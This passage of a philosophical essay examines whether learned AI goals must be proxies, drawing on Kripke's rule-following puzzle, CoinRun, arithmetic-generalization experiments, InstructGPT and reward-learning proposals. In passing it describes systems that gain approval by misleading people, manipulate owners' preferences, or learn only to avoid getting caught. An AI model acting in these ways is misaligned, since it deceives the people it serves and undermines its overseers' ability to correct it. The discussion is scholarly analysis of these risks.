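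Others have suggested that Anna means addition because it is the simpler hypothesis. Goodman had already seen a difficulty with this. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue before t and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", just as English speakers need one to define "grue". Kowalenko constructs an arithmetical version by changing the definition of quus and adding a partner, quinus:

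| | Both numbers below 57 | Both numbers 57 or more |
|---|---|---|
| x quus y | x + y | x − y |
| x quinus y | x − y | x + y |

To someone whose basic operations are quus and quinus, plus is the complicated operation, because they have to define it as quus for small numbers and quinus for large ones.

David Lewis thought that the simple answer was still right, if we accept that some things really are more alike than others, whatever language we use to describe them. On his view, continuing to add when the numbers get big is doing the same thing as before, and nothing in Anna amounts to an intention to do something different, so she intends addition. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both the properties of physical objects and mathematical functions. Another objection is that Anna knows what she means without working out which hypothesis best fits her past usage.

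The objection about self-knowledge has little force here, since a machine can seek coins without knowing that it does. Lewis's remark suggests that engineers could check whether any part of a network handles numbers of 57 or more differently. Experiments can address the separate question of whether learning algorithms favour simple rules.

In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke concedes that no fact about Anna makes it true that she means addition. People are still entitled to say that she does, as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, and saying so is useful when they buy five apples from her. Somebody who had lived alone on an island from birth would have nobody to check his answers against, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

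Blackburn replies that a community is no better off than the islander. Its members' combined dispositions are still finite, so they also fit a function that differs from addition for numbers nobody could ever reach. And whatever seems right to the whole community will be right, since no one else can correct it.

The remaining answer is that nobody should try to provide what the sceptic asks for. John McDowell traces the puzzle to the assumption that whatever is in Anna's mind needs an interpretation before it can guide what she does. Each interpretation would then need another. McDowell rejects the assumption, arguing that understanding "plus" is not a matter of interpreting it, and that the fact that Anna means addition cannot be explained in terms that leave out meaning and understanding. Kripke had called a similar move desperate, because it does not explain how a state of a finite mind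 can cover infinitely many cases. Hannah Ginsborg takes a middle position. She holds that Anna is disposed to answer 125 and also takes that answer to be appropriate, in a basic sense that does not depend on her already grasping a rule. Ginsborg's critics reply that the pattern of answers Anna finds appropriate will also fit more than one rule.

Philosophers have not agreed on any of these answers, so it would be rash to base a conclusion about AI on one of them. But we can judge how much the puzzle supports the proxy argument without choosing between them.

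### The designers learned from examples too

The sceptic's argument doesn't depend on Anna being human. Boghossian pointed out that such arguments use only the features of meaning and content, so they would apply to "anything said to possess content, whether it was mental or ...". If a machine has goals, the arguments apply to it, but they also apply to the people who built it.

The designers of the CoinRun experiment learned the word "coin" from a finite number of coins. They had thought about only finitely many levels when they formed the intention that the agent should get the coin, so their intention has as many deviant interpretations as the agent's goal. Perhaps they intended the agent to get the coin in every level that anyone would think about before 2030, and to reach the wall in all the others. This interpretation is absurd, but no more so than quus, and if the sceptic is right,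 no fact about the designers rules it out.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the puzzle to argue that every learned goal is a divergent proxy. A divergent proxy differs from the intended goal in some possible situation, so the intended goal must require something definite in that situation. If finite facts cannot determine what the agent's goal requires in a level nobody has thought of, they also cannot determine what the designers' goal requires there, so the learned goal has nothing to differ from.

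If nothing settles how a finite learner's rule extends to new cases, then the intended goal is as unsettled as the learned one, and "proxy" no longer marks a contrast between them. If something does settle it, whether dispositions, simplicity, a shared practice or a basic kind of grasp, then a learner can have a definite goal despite a finite education. One would have to examine a particular machine to find out whether it has what is needed and, if so, which goal it has.

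The parity argument doesn't show that machines share their designers' goals, since two pupils who learn from the same sums may each continue in a definite but different way. It also doesn't excuse the CoinRun agent's failure, because the designers' intention was clear enough by any ordinary standard when the agent ran past a coin in the middle of the level.

A defender of the proxy argument might say that people generalize from examples in similar ways because they have similar brains and lives, and that a neural network shares neither. That may well be a reason to expect networks to generalize differently. But this is a claim about inductive bias, so it does not follow from the number of examples and needs evidence about how networks learn.

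### A living practice of correction

One could try to restore the difference between people and machines by naming something only people have. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) suggest a candidate in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, where they apply Kripke's argument to language models. A model's training examples correspond to Anna's past sums. Doing well on new questions, even ones quite unlike the training data, only adds more cases to a finite list.

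Barman and colleagues consider several replies. One is that a model assigns probabilities to words in contexts it has never met, much as a glass is disposed to break in places it has never been. They answer that this justifies nothing about new contexts unless those contexts resemble the old ones, which is what the sceptic doubts. Another reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit. A learner reading an endless list of numbers can assume that they are all positive and change its mind at the first negative one. It will change its mind at most once and end up with the right answer. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes that "all" and "positive" keep their meanings as the list grows.

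In discussing Kripke's own solution, they distinguish people from models. Other people hold a speaker to a rule by correcting her as part of an ongoing practice, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

This is partly right. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so a model that one user corrects may well make the same mistake with another, whereas a child who mispronounces a word may learn to say it correctly within hours. But Barman and colleagues are comparing a speaker in everyday life with a model during a test. A pupil taking an exam also faces a fixed list of questions with nobody to correct her, and she still means addition while she answers them. Outside tests, users often object to a model's answers during a conversation, and developers collect complaints and train the next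 version on them.

It is also unclear what the practice could do for people that it could not do for machines. If it settles new cases only when they come up and people respond to them, then there is no right answer yet in situations nobody has met, and the designers' goal is unsettled there too. If it somehow settles new cases in advance, then it also settles whether a machine's answers to them are right. A model that says 5 instead of 125 has broken the community's rule for "plus" in that case.

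Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a practice can fix which answers are correct without showing what ability produces them. So two systems could give the same correct answers for quite different reasons, and one of them may be much more likely to go wrong later, though this could also be true of two people.

Someone who thinks that grasp of a rule is basic could say that only people have it. That may be right, but people acquire it after finitely many examples. If machines cannot, the reason must be some other difference between machines and people, not the finite number of examples. Theories of what a mental state is about give more specific accounts of what that difference might be.

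### Addition beyond the trained length

Experiments can test whether networks continue a rule as people would. Barman and colleagues further trained six small language models on addition, using 50,000 sums for each, with numbers up to a fixed length. The largest model had about seven billion weights. The researchers then tested each model on new sums with numbers of the same lengths, one or two digits longer, and three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

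| Model | Longest numbers in training | Added help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | none | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
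| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Only three of the six models scored near ceiling at the trained lengths when they learned from ordinary text alone, although Barman and colleagues describe the models as doing so. The two oldest, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only 30% and 36% of sums right at those lengths. With a special encoding of numbers, all six scored above 97% there, but their accuracy still fell to between 0.1% and about 10% on the longest sums.

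Kripke's plus/quus problem does not predict what anyone will do, so the paper is wrong to present the problem as predicting this collapse. The problem arises for Anna even if she gives the correct sum every time, and it would arise for a model that added perfectly at every length anyone tried. The collapse at seven digits is ordinary evidence against the hypothesis that the model can add numbers of any length, just as the agent's behavior when the coin is in the middle of a level is evidence against the hypothesis that it wants the coin.

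The experiment works only if Kripke's sceptic is wrong. The researchers mark an answer to a 24-digit sum as an error because it differs from the result of adding the numbers. They therefore assume that the question was about addition, although the people who wrote it had done only finitely many sums.

The three results for Qwen3-0.6B are the most informative. The model trained on sums of up to 20 digits each time, but its accuracy on the longest sums was 0%, 10% or 34%, depending on what the researchers had added. The most successful modification shows the network which digits are in the same column but contains no instructions for carrying. Barman and colleagues call it an inductive bias that constrains how the model extends its finite examples, and say it accounts for most of the result.

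The failures show that these networks, trained in these ways, did not learn to add numbers of arbitrary length, but another network might still be able to learn this from finite examples. Adding one column involves two digits and possibly a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and the rest is moving one place to the left and repeating. A modest set of examples can include all 200 cases. These networks apparently failed to learn to treat the twenty-first column like the first twenty. Part of the trouble may also have been in representing the longer numbers rather than adding them, since Barman and colleagues note that their test does not fully separate the two abilities.

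### Large models and word problems

Barman and colleagues also tested ten models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion weights, without training them for the task. The test used 214 pairs of school word problems, with the same structure shared by both problems in a pair. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 for different purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each.

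The researchers first asked each model to solve the laboratory problem directly. Separately, they gave it the problem about Janet, with a letter for each quantity, and asked for a general formula. The correct formula is (a − b − c) × d. They then asked the model to apply its own formula to the laboratory's numbers, which gives (347 − 53 − 89) × 17 = 3,485. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored almost the same when solving the problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to produce a formula and use it, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-8B only 72.0%, a difference that a test of direct answers alone would have missed.

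The scores fell much further when the researchers increased the quantities so that the largest in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B dropped to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 59.3% with the original numbers, dropped to 2.3%. Llama still produced the right formula more than 85% of the time.

Qwen3-32B found the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. In those cases, it reached the correct answer 181 times with ordinary numbers and 90 times with very large ones. When the researchers gave it the large quantities already matched to their letters and asked for the answer directly, without a formula, it did about equally badly, at 45.3%. The obvious explanation is that it is bad at arithmetic with 13-digit numbers when it has no calculator and its extended reasoning is switched off, as it was throughout this test. Many people who understand the problem about Janet would also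 get the arithmetic wrong. These errors therefore don't show that the models had learned some other rule that happens to agree with the right one for small numbers.

A model can also get the right answer without following the rule it was given. In another test, the researchers gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the correct answer, 96,460, but its written steps led to 100,000. It must have reached the sum in some other way. Its accuracy fell to 39% for 35-digit numbers, so whatever it was doing instead became less reliable as the numbers grew.

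## Whether the intended goal exists only in the designers' minds

According to the third step of the proxy argument, whatever distinguishes the intended goal from its rivals exists only in the designers' minds. This is an odd claim about CoinRun, where anyone can read the line of code that gives the reward for touching the coin. The step is more plausible for goals such as being helpful or honest, which nobody has managed to write down completely, but it is also less clear what "the intended goal" refers to in those cases.

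### Four candidates

The phrase could refer to at least four things:

- what the designers consciously had in mind
- the specification they wrote
- the scores they gave in training
- how they would judge new cases after thinking them over

Suppose a company trains an assistant to draft messages. When the developers talk about honesty, they are thinking of an assistant that doesn't make up facts when it answers its user. They write "Always be honest" in its specification. During training, the raters give high marks to any well-written message that does what the user asked. After release, one user wants a message telling a friend that dinner will be just the two of them, when thirty people are waiting to surprise her. Another wants a message telling an investor that sales have doubled, when they have fallen.

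| Candidate for the intended goal | Surprise party | False sales figures |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers had in mind | no answer | no answer |
| The written specification | refuse | refuse |
| The scores, extended in the obvious way | write it | write it |
| The developers' judgement after reflection | write it | refuse |

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, asks whether "Always be honest" forbids white lies, or true statements that mislead. Kokotajlo distinguishes the specification, the developers' intentions and the behaviour that training rewards, any of which an AI system might end up following. Shah and colleagues use a similar division, in which the "ideal objective" describes the good behaviour that the designers "have in mind". That description combines the first and last candidates, because designers have nothing in mind about most of the situations their system will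 meet.

The third step is true of the developers' conscious thoughts, but these cover too few cases to serve as the standard for a learned goal. The specification is a document and the scores are records, so neither is in anyone's mind. The developers' reflective judgements are the closest to what people usually mean by the intended goal, but those aren't in anyone's mind yet. The developers still have to think about the surprise party, and their answer may depend on which arguments they hear first. There may also be hundreds of developers, as Kokotajlo points out, and they may not agree.

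### InstructGPT and the shoplifter

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, shows how hard these candidates can be to separate in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had learned to continue text, to follow instructions instead. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' answers. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

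InstructGPT's designers wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless, but when someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training included few harmful questions. On harmless questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same answers, so the model could have learned the first goal from feedback that was entirely correct.

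Another possible explanation is that the model was giving the kind of answer that scored well in training. The researchers had told the labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so a labeller who followed the instructions might well have ranked the shoplifting advice above a polite refusal. For the final evaluation, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were "what we really care about".

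Shah and colleagues say that the model's goal misgeneralized if the labellers would have preferred the refusal, but that the feedback was at fault if they would have preferred the advice. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that the labellers would have disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which kind of failure this was.

The intended goal may stay unclear however much anyone investigates. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each to save money. So the ranking of a harmful answer could depend on which contractor saw it.

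The reward model averages such disagreements. Let d be its score for the advice minus its score for the refusal, and let p be the fraction of labellers who prefer the advice. Training penalizes the reward model by this amount on average:

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The penalty is smallest when σ(d) = p, that is, when d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 60% of labellers prefer the advice, d is about 0.41. If they split evenly, d is zero, and the scores used to train the language model favour neither answer.

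We also have to decide which instructions the imaginary labellers follow, since the training and evaluation instructions could lead to opposite verdicts. The researchers had not settled this themselves. They knowingly let the model give harmful answers when users asked for them, because training it to refuse required difficult design decisions that they left for later. They noted that whether an output is harmful depends on its use, since toxic text can help someone build a toxicity filter. Even under the evaluation instructions, labellers had to use their best judgement and could rank a much more helpful answer above a slightly less harmful one when the stakes were low.

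Most developers would probably decide, on reflection, that an assistant shouldn't coach shoplifters. They might never agree about a novelist who wants to write a realistic poisoning scene, or a tenant who asks how to pick the lock on her own door. If no fact about the developers determines what they want in such a case, the intended goal is indeterminate there, and it makes no sense to ask whether a system that answers the novelist is pursuing a proxy. This is ordinary vagueness, unlike Kripke's puzzle, which would make even the designers' wishes about coins indeterminate.

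The intended goal is easier to learn when the designers' views are partly unsettled. In the earlier example with ten features, suppose that the designers have settled judgments about 1,000 of the 1,024 situations but not about the other 24. Then 2^24, or about 17 million, complete labellings are equally good versions of what they want. A system that matches any of them has the intended goal, insofar as there is one, and a proxy diverges from that goal only if it disagrees with the designers about at least one of the 1,000 settled situations. The 24 open cases still matter because the system will do something in each of them, and the learning algorithm's biases will determine what it does unless somebody decides.

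### Rewards outside the situations they were written for

Extending a reward to new situations is easy in CoinRun, but not when people supply the scores. *Pop quiz*, an Alignment Forum post about classifying alignment failures, points out that the rewards people "would have" given depend on which counterfactual we choose. If the new situation is very different from the old ones, even the people who gave the reward may have several reasonable ways to extend it. *Outer vs inner misalignment* argues that this makes it harder to distinguish a wrong reward from a misgeneralized goal.

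According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, most descriptive words stand for collections of features that usually occur together. When only some of the features are present, the word no longer clearly applies. Before mechanical ventilators, for example, breathing, heartbeat and brain activity stopped at nearly the same time, so a law about the dead did not need to say which of them mattered. Once doctors could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped working, somebody had to decide. Studying what earlier lawmakers had in mind would not have helped much. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for the general task of safely extending a concept or goal from the context where it was defined to a wider one, and they argue that AI alignment requires it.

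A reward that nobody gave had no effect on training. If the raters would have misjudged a situation that never arose, correcting their view of it would not have changed the trained system. Hypothetical rewards can therefore help describe what the designers want, but they can't explain why a system learned what it did. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking how much the actual training rewards would have had to change to prevent the bad behaviour. This avoids the need to judge situations that never arose, but someone must already have judged the behaviour to be bad.

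Another approach is to treat the written reward as evidence of what its writer wanted. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward function, written for clear weather, may not mention slowing down on wet roads. That omission does not imply that the engineers wanted the car to skid.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, but the robot comes to lava. Its terrain detector has never encountered lava, so the detector's output is meaningless and the reward is arbitrary. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava.

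In their method, the robot instead works out which true goals would have led Alice to write that reward for the places she was thinking of. The method assumes that

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the value, by Alice's true goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Since that environment contains no lava, a goal that penalizes lava and a goal that ignores it make her written reward equally likely. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava.

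Uncertainty about the lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose that the robot loses 1 point per step, and that the route through the lava takes 5 steps and the route around it takes 9. Crossing the lava might be worth −100, 0 or +100, with equal probability. On average, the direct route scores −5, which is still better than −9. The robot goes around only if it gives extra weight to the worst possibility, a score of −105. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, and in their simulations the robot avoids the lava. However, it may also avoid harmless things that Alice forgot to mention, such as a freshly painted cycle lane.

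### Making the designers' wishes the goal

If the designers can't put all their wishes into a system, perhaps they can give it the goal of doing whatever they wish. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine has not read the contents. As it learns about the person who wrote them, its beliefs about the goal change, but the goal stays the same.

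*Assistance games* are a mathematical version of this idea. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what she wants, and the robot learns about it from her actions.

In their example, each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and θ is actually 0.52, so she values paperclips slightly more than staples.

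If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips. The robot will infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own two items, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total value of 51. Her choice lets the robot act on a wish that nobody programmed into it or told it in words. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of teaching in solutions to larger games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

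A sceptic will answer that people also have to supply this goal by finite means. The designers of the game chose which values θ can take, what probabilities the robot starts with, and how it assumes people behave. If the person cares whether the wire is recycled, the robot will not discover this however long it watches her, because no value of θ can express it. Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Petersen says that a related proposal by Bostrom pushes much of the problem back a step, since somebody still has to specify the criterion for the right values.

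If a system has to learn the goal "do what the designers want" in training, it could learn "do what the designers will approve of" instead. Both goals lead to the same actions as long as the designers understand what the system has done. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may result in goal misgeneralization when two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training, as these would.

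The sceptic is right that designers still have only finite means to convey an indirect goal, but they have less to convey. They have to get across whose wishes count and what it is to wish for something, and the system can find out much of the rest, whereas a direct goal requires them to get surprise parties, wet roads and lava right one by one. But one mistake in an indirect goal can affect everything. For example, a system that aims at approval will go wrong wherever it can gain approval by misleading people.

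Petersen describes a further danger he calls "thinkful wishing". A system that revises its goal based on evidence may favour whichever version is easiest to satisfy. In the office-supplies game, the person's preference is fixed, so the robot gains nothing by trying to change it. But real preferences change, so a robot that is much better at making staples might find it worthwhile to talk its owner into liking them.

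### Openness to correction

Designers can also correct a system after they release it. *Outer vs inner misalignment* contrasts systems whose goals change readily in response to new feedback with systems whose goals persist despite many penalties. Correction doesn't refute the proxy argument's premises, because each correction is one more example, and there will always be situations in which nobody has corrected the system yet.

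Designers don't have to get every case right in advance if they can notice and fix mistakes before they do much harm. They can also wait until a novelist asks about a poison to decide how the system should respond, so that a person settles the open cases rather than the learning algorithm. This works only if the early mistakes are reversible and the penalties change the goal itself. A penalized system might instead learn only that people tend to catch that kind of misbehaviour.

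Shah and colleagues discuss a more cautious system, which would keep all the functions that fit the training data and ask people before acting wherever those functions disagree. Taken literally, this means asking about everything new. In the ten-feature example, the labellings that fit the 900 labels disagree about every one of the other 124 situations. To be useful, the system has to dismiss some functions as too silly to ask about, and it can't learn which ones from the training examples.

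### How hearers recover an unstated aim

In conversation, people rule out implausible interpretations of what they hear. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we take her to mean that not all of them are, because otherwise she would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice to compare their robot to a listener who reasons this way. The robot can learn something from how Alice scored grass, because she had grass in front of her when she wrote the reward, but it can't learn anything from her silence about lava, because she had none in front of her.

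InstructGPT's labellers depended on the same skill. They had never met the users whose requests they read, but the evaluation instructions counted answering the question a user "meant to ask" as helpful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers could misread a user's intention, but they found considerable agreement between separate groups of labellers. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the first group's screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. When the researchers trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others, the models predicted 69.6% of the new labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from and 50% for guessing.

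Both groups came from the same two hiring platforms, so people elsewhere might not agree, but the result suggests that most of what the reward models learned was not unique to the people who taught them. The third step of the argument is therefore wrong as it stands. Other people can often tell what someone intends, even in cases she has never spelled out.

A programmer who read CoinRun's reward code would see that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the agent observed only pixels and could not read the code. A language model can read its instructions and often infers what their writer meant.

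Inferring an aim is still different from adopting it, as Soares argued about happiness. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for each rat's tail they handed in. Some cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, though they presumably understood that the officials wanted fewer rats.

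## What makes a learned goal about one thing rather than its stand-in

The rat catchers of Hanoi could have said that they wanted the money. The CoinRun agent can't say what it is after, and during training it would have behaved the same way whether its goal was to reach the coin or the wall. If its goal is about one and not the other, something must make it so. Philosophers have long studied what makes a state of mind about one thing rather than another. They have mostly focused on beliefs and perceptions, but their theories also have implications for the CoinRun agent.

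### Dogs and badly lit horses

A simple theory is that a state in someone's brain means "dog" because dogs cause it. But a horse in poor light may cause the same state. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use this example to explain what Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. On the simple theory, though, the state means "dog or horse in poor light", because both cause it, so the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning would rule out any other error.

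Perhaps only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out several objections from Fodor. The state might then mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". Even if it means "dog" in good light, we would still have to explain why it means that at dusk. And even under normal conditions, a dog causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so the state could be about the image. According to the encyclopedia, no solution has won general agreement.

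Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise the difficulty for a network that engineers have trained to spot stop signs in photographs. The network responds to a very complicated property of the pixels, S, which most of the training photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. If someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, the network may stop responding to a photograph of a stop sign. This is a mistake if the network was detecting stop signs, but correct if it was detecting S, because the altered photograph lacks S.

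CoinRun is a harder case than the horse because the wall was there in every training level, while the horse appears only occasionally. Fodor had a similar case, in which frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Suppose the flies in some pond are the only small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at either has always fed the frogs equally well, so it is unclear whether the frog's brain represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

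### What the state was selected for

*Teleosemantics* explains meaning in terms of purpose. A heart's function is to pump blood, since natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood. A damaged heart still has that function even if it can't perform it. If a state's meaning depends on its function, the state can also fail to perform that function, so it can be mistaken. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, several versions allow functions to come from learning rather than genetic evolution, so they can apply to a trained network.

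Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He noticed a problem with this in certain marine bacteria, whose tiny magnets draw them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature definitely represents something only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. The CoinRun agent had stopped learning by the time the researchers moved the coin, so by this standard it may not have definitely represented either the coin or the wall. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement, which would also have excluded innate perception.

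Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching mechanism survived because it fed frogs, and it fed them when the state occurred while food was present. So the state means "frog food here", even when a speck of dirt causes it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar rule, that a state leading to some behaviour represents whatever condition ensures that the behaviour will achieve its end.

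Karen Neander holds instead that what a state represents depends on what the system was selected for responding to. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. On her theory, the frog's visual state means that something small, dark and moving is there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the leading theories as well equipped to handle the frog, whereas *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that nobody has a convincing solution. These judgements can be reconciled, because each theory gives a definite answer but the theories disagree about what the answer is.

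### What caused the reward

The theories also disagree about the wall-seeker. Some state inside it makes it run to the right. Since the coin and the wall were always together in training, a list of levels and scores can't show whether that state is about the coin or the wall.

We can separate the coin from the wall by asking which one caused the reward. The agent would still have scored 10 without the wall, as long as the coin was within reach, but it would have scored nothing without the coin. Running right therefore succeeded because there was a coin to the right, and by Millikan's or Papineau's rule the state means "coin that way". So when the wall-seeker runs past a coin on a ledge, its target is still the coin, but it misrepresents where the coin is. Neander's theory covers only perception, but if we extend it to this case, the state is about the look of the wall, because that is what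 the network learned to respond to.

Paul Pietroski invented some creatures that make the first verdict seem odd. The snorf hunt the kimu at dawn. A mutation leads some kimu to notice red things and approach them, so they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, who are bad at climbing. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would approach it. Papineau replies that if the state never does anything except keep the kimu away from snorf, it is natural enough to say that it represents safety. If the kimu also used their vision to find apples and avoid blood, the state would represent redness. Similarly, a network that used its record of the wall's position for many purposes would represent the wall, regardless of what the state that sends it to the right represents.

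Suppose two laboratories train agents from the same starting weights, with the same random numbers and levels. In these levels the coin is fixed to the wall, so an agent always touches both at once. One laboratory's code rewards touching the coin, and the other's rewards touching the wall. The agents get identical rewards, so the training algorithm makes identical adjustments and produces identical networks. By Millikan's or Papineau's rule, one agent's goal is to reach coins and the other's is to reach walls. Yet if both laboratories now move the coin from the wall to a ledge, the two agents will do the same thing.

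The history of reward can settle what counts as a mistake for an agent, but not what the agent will do. This makes it a rather too easy way to defeat the proxy argument. As long as the scores were right, an agent that learned to follow something that merely accompanied the coin still counts as having the coin as its target. The same is true of the agent that comes to prefer the wall in its millionth level. That preference was never rewarded in training, so it has no function, and the agent counts as a coin-seeker with a fault. This is a respectable answer to Kripke's sceptic, since it gives a reason to treat the preference for the wall as an error, but the agent will still fail anyone who relies on it to get the coin in that level.

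On a history-based theory, an agent can still learn the wrong goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Unlike the wall in CoinRun, the keys had helped to cause the reward. On Papineau's account, a desire aims at the effect that is its own specific job, as the heart's job is to pump blood and not to do everything that good circulation makes possible. If the agent has something like a desire that makes it collect keys, that desire's specific job is presumably to get keys. The agent would then really have a different goal from its designers, even though every reward was correct.

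The same idea might help with a more worrying rival, the goal of getting points. Touching the coin caused the code to add points, and the points caused the training algorithm to change the weights, so training favoured getting points as much as getting coins. One could say that the agent's specific function ends at the coin, because a later failure in the scoring code isn't a failure of the agent. But one could also say that its function is only to move right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether specific functions fully solve this kind of problem.

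### Why reinforcement might produce goals

All this assumes that the agent has a goal. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning have goals, and that systems trained by supervised learning, where the feedback gives the correct answer to each input, do not. Its examples are DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and AlexNet, which learned to label photographs. Both learned to respond selectively to their inputs. But DQN's moves change what appears on the screen and what it can do afterwards, while AlexNet's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

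To score well, DQN therefore has to learn to make moves that pay off only later. It does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the algorithm adjusts the estimate in the direction of this difference:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. s′ is the agent's new situation after the move, and Q(s′, a′) is its current estimate of the value of the move that looks best from there. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent jumps off a ledge. The jump earns nothing, but the agent lands beside a coin, where its best action has an estimated value of 10. If it had valued the jump at 0, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for jumping goes up. In this way, credit for the coin passes back to the moves that led to it.

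In Butlin's view, this kind of learning gives a goal to the whole system and not just functions to its parts. We can explain the jump by what it contributes to reward over the whole game. A system that has stopped learning still has goals, because its moves still result from the process that gave it those goals. A network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves would have no goals, although it might play just as well. Butlin also denies that language models trained only to predict text have goals, since their predictions don't affect what they read next. His reasoning suggests that models trained by reinforcement to carry out long tasks could have goals.

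Butlin distinguishes this sense of "goal" from having a goal in mind, and from goal-directed as opposed to habitual behaviour. So his account doesn't show that the CoinRun agent represents a goal and plans towards it. We also can't use it to tell whether the agent's goal is the coin or the reward, because it explains the agent's moves by their contribution to reward in either case.

### Swampman

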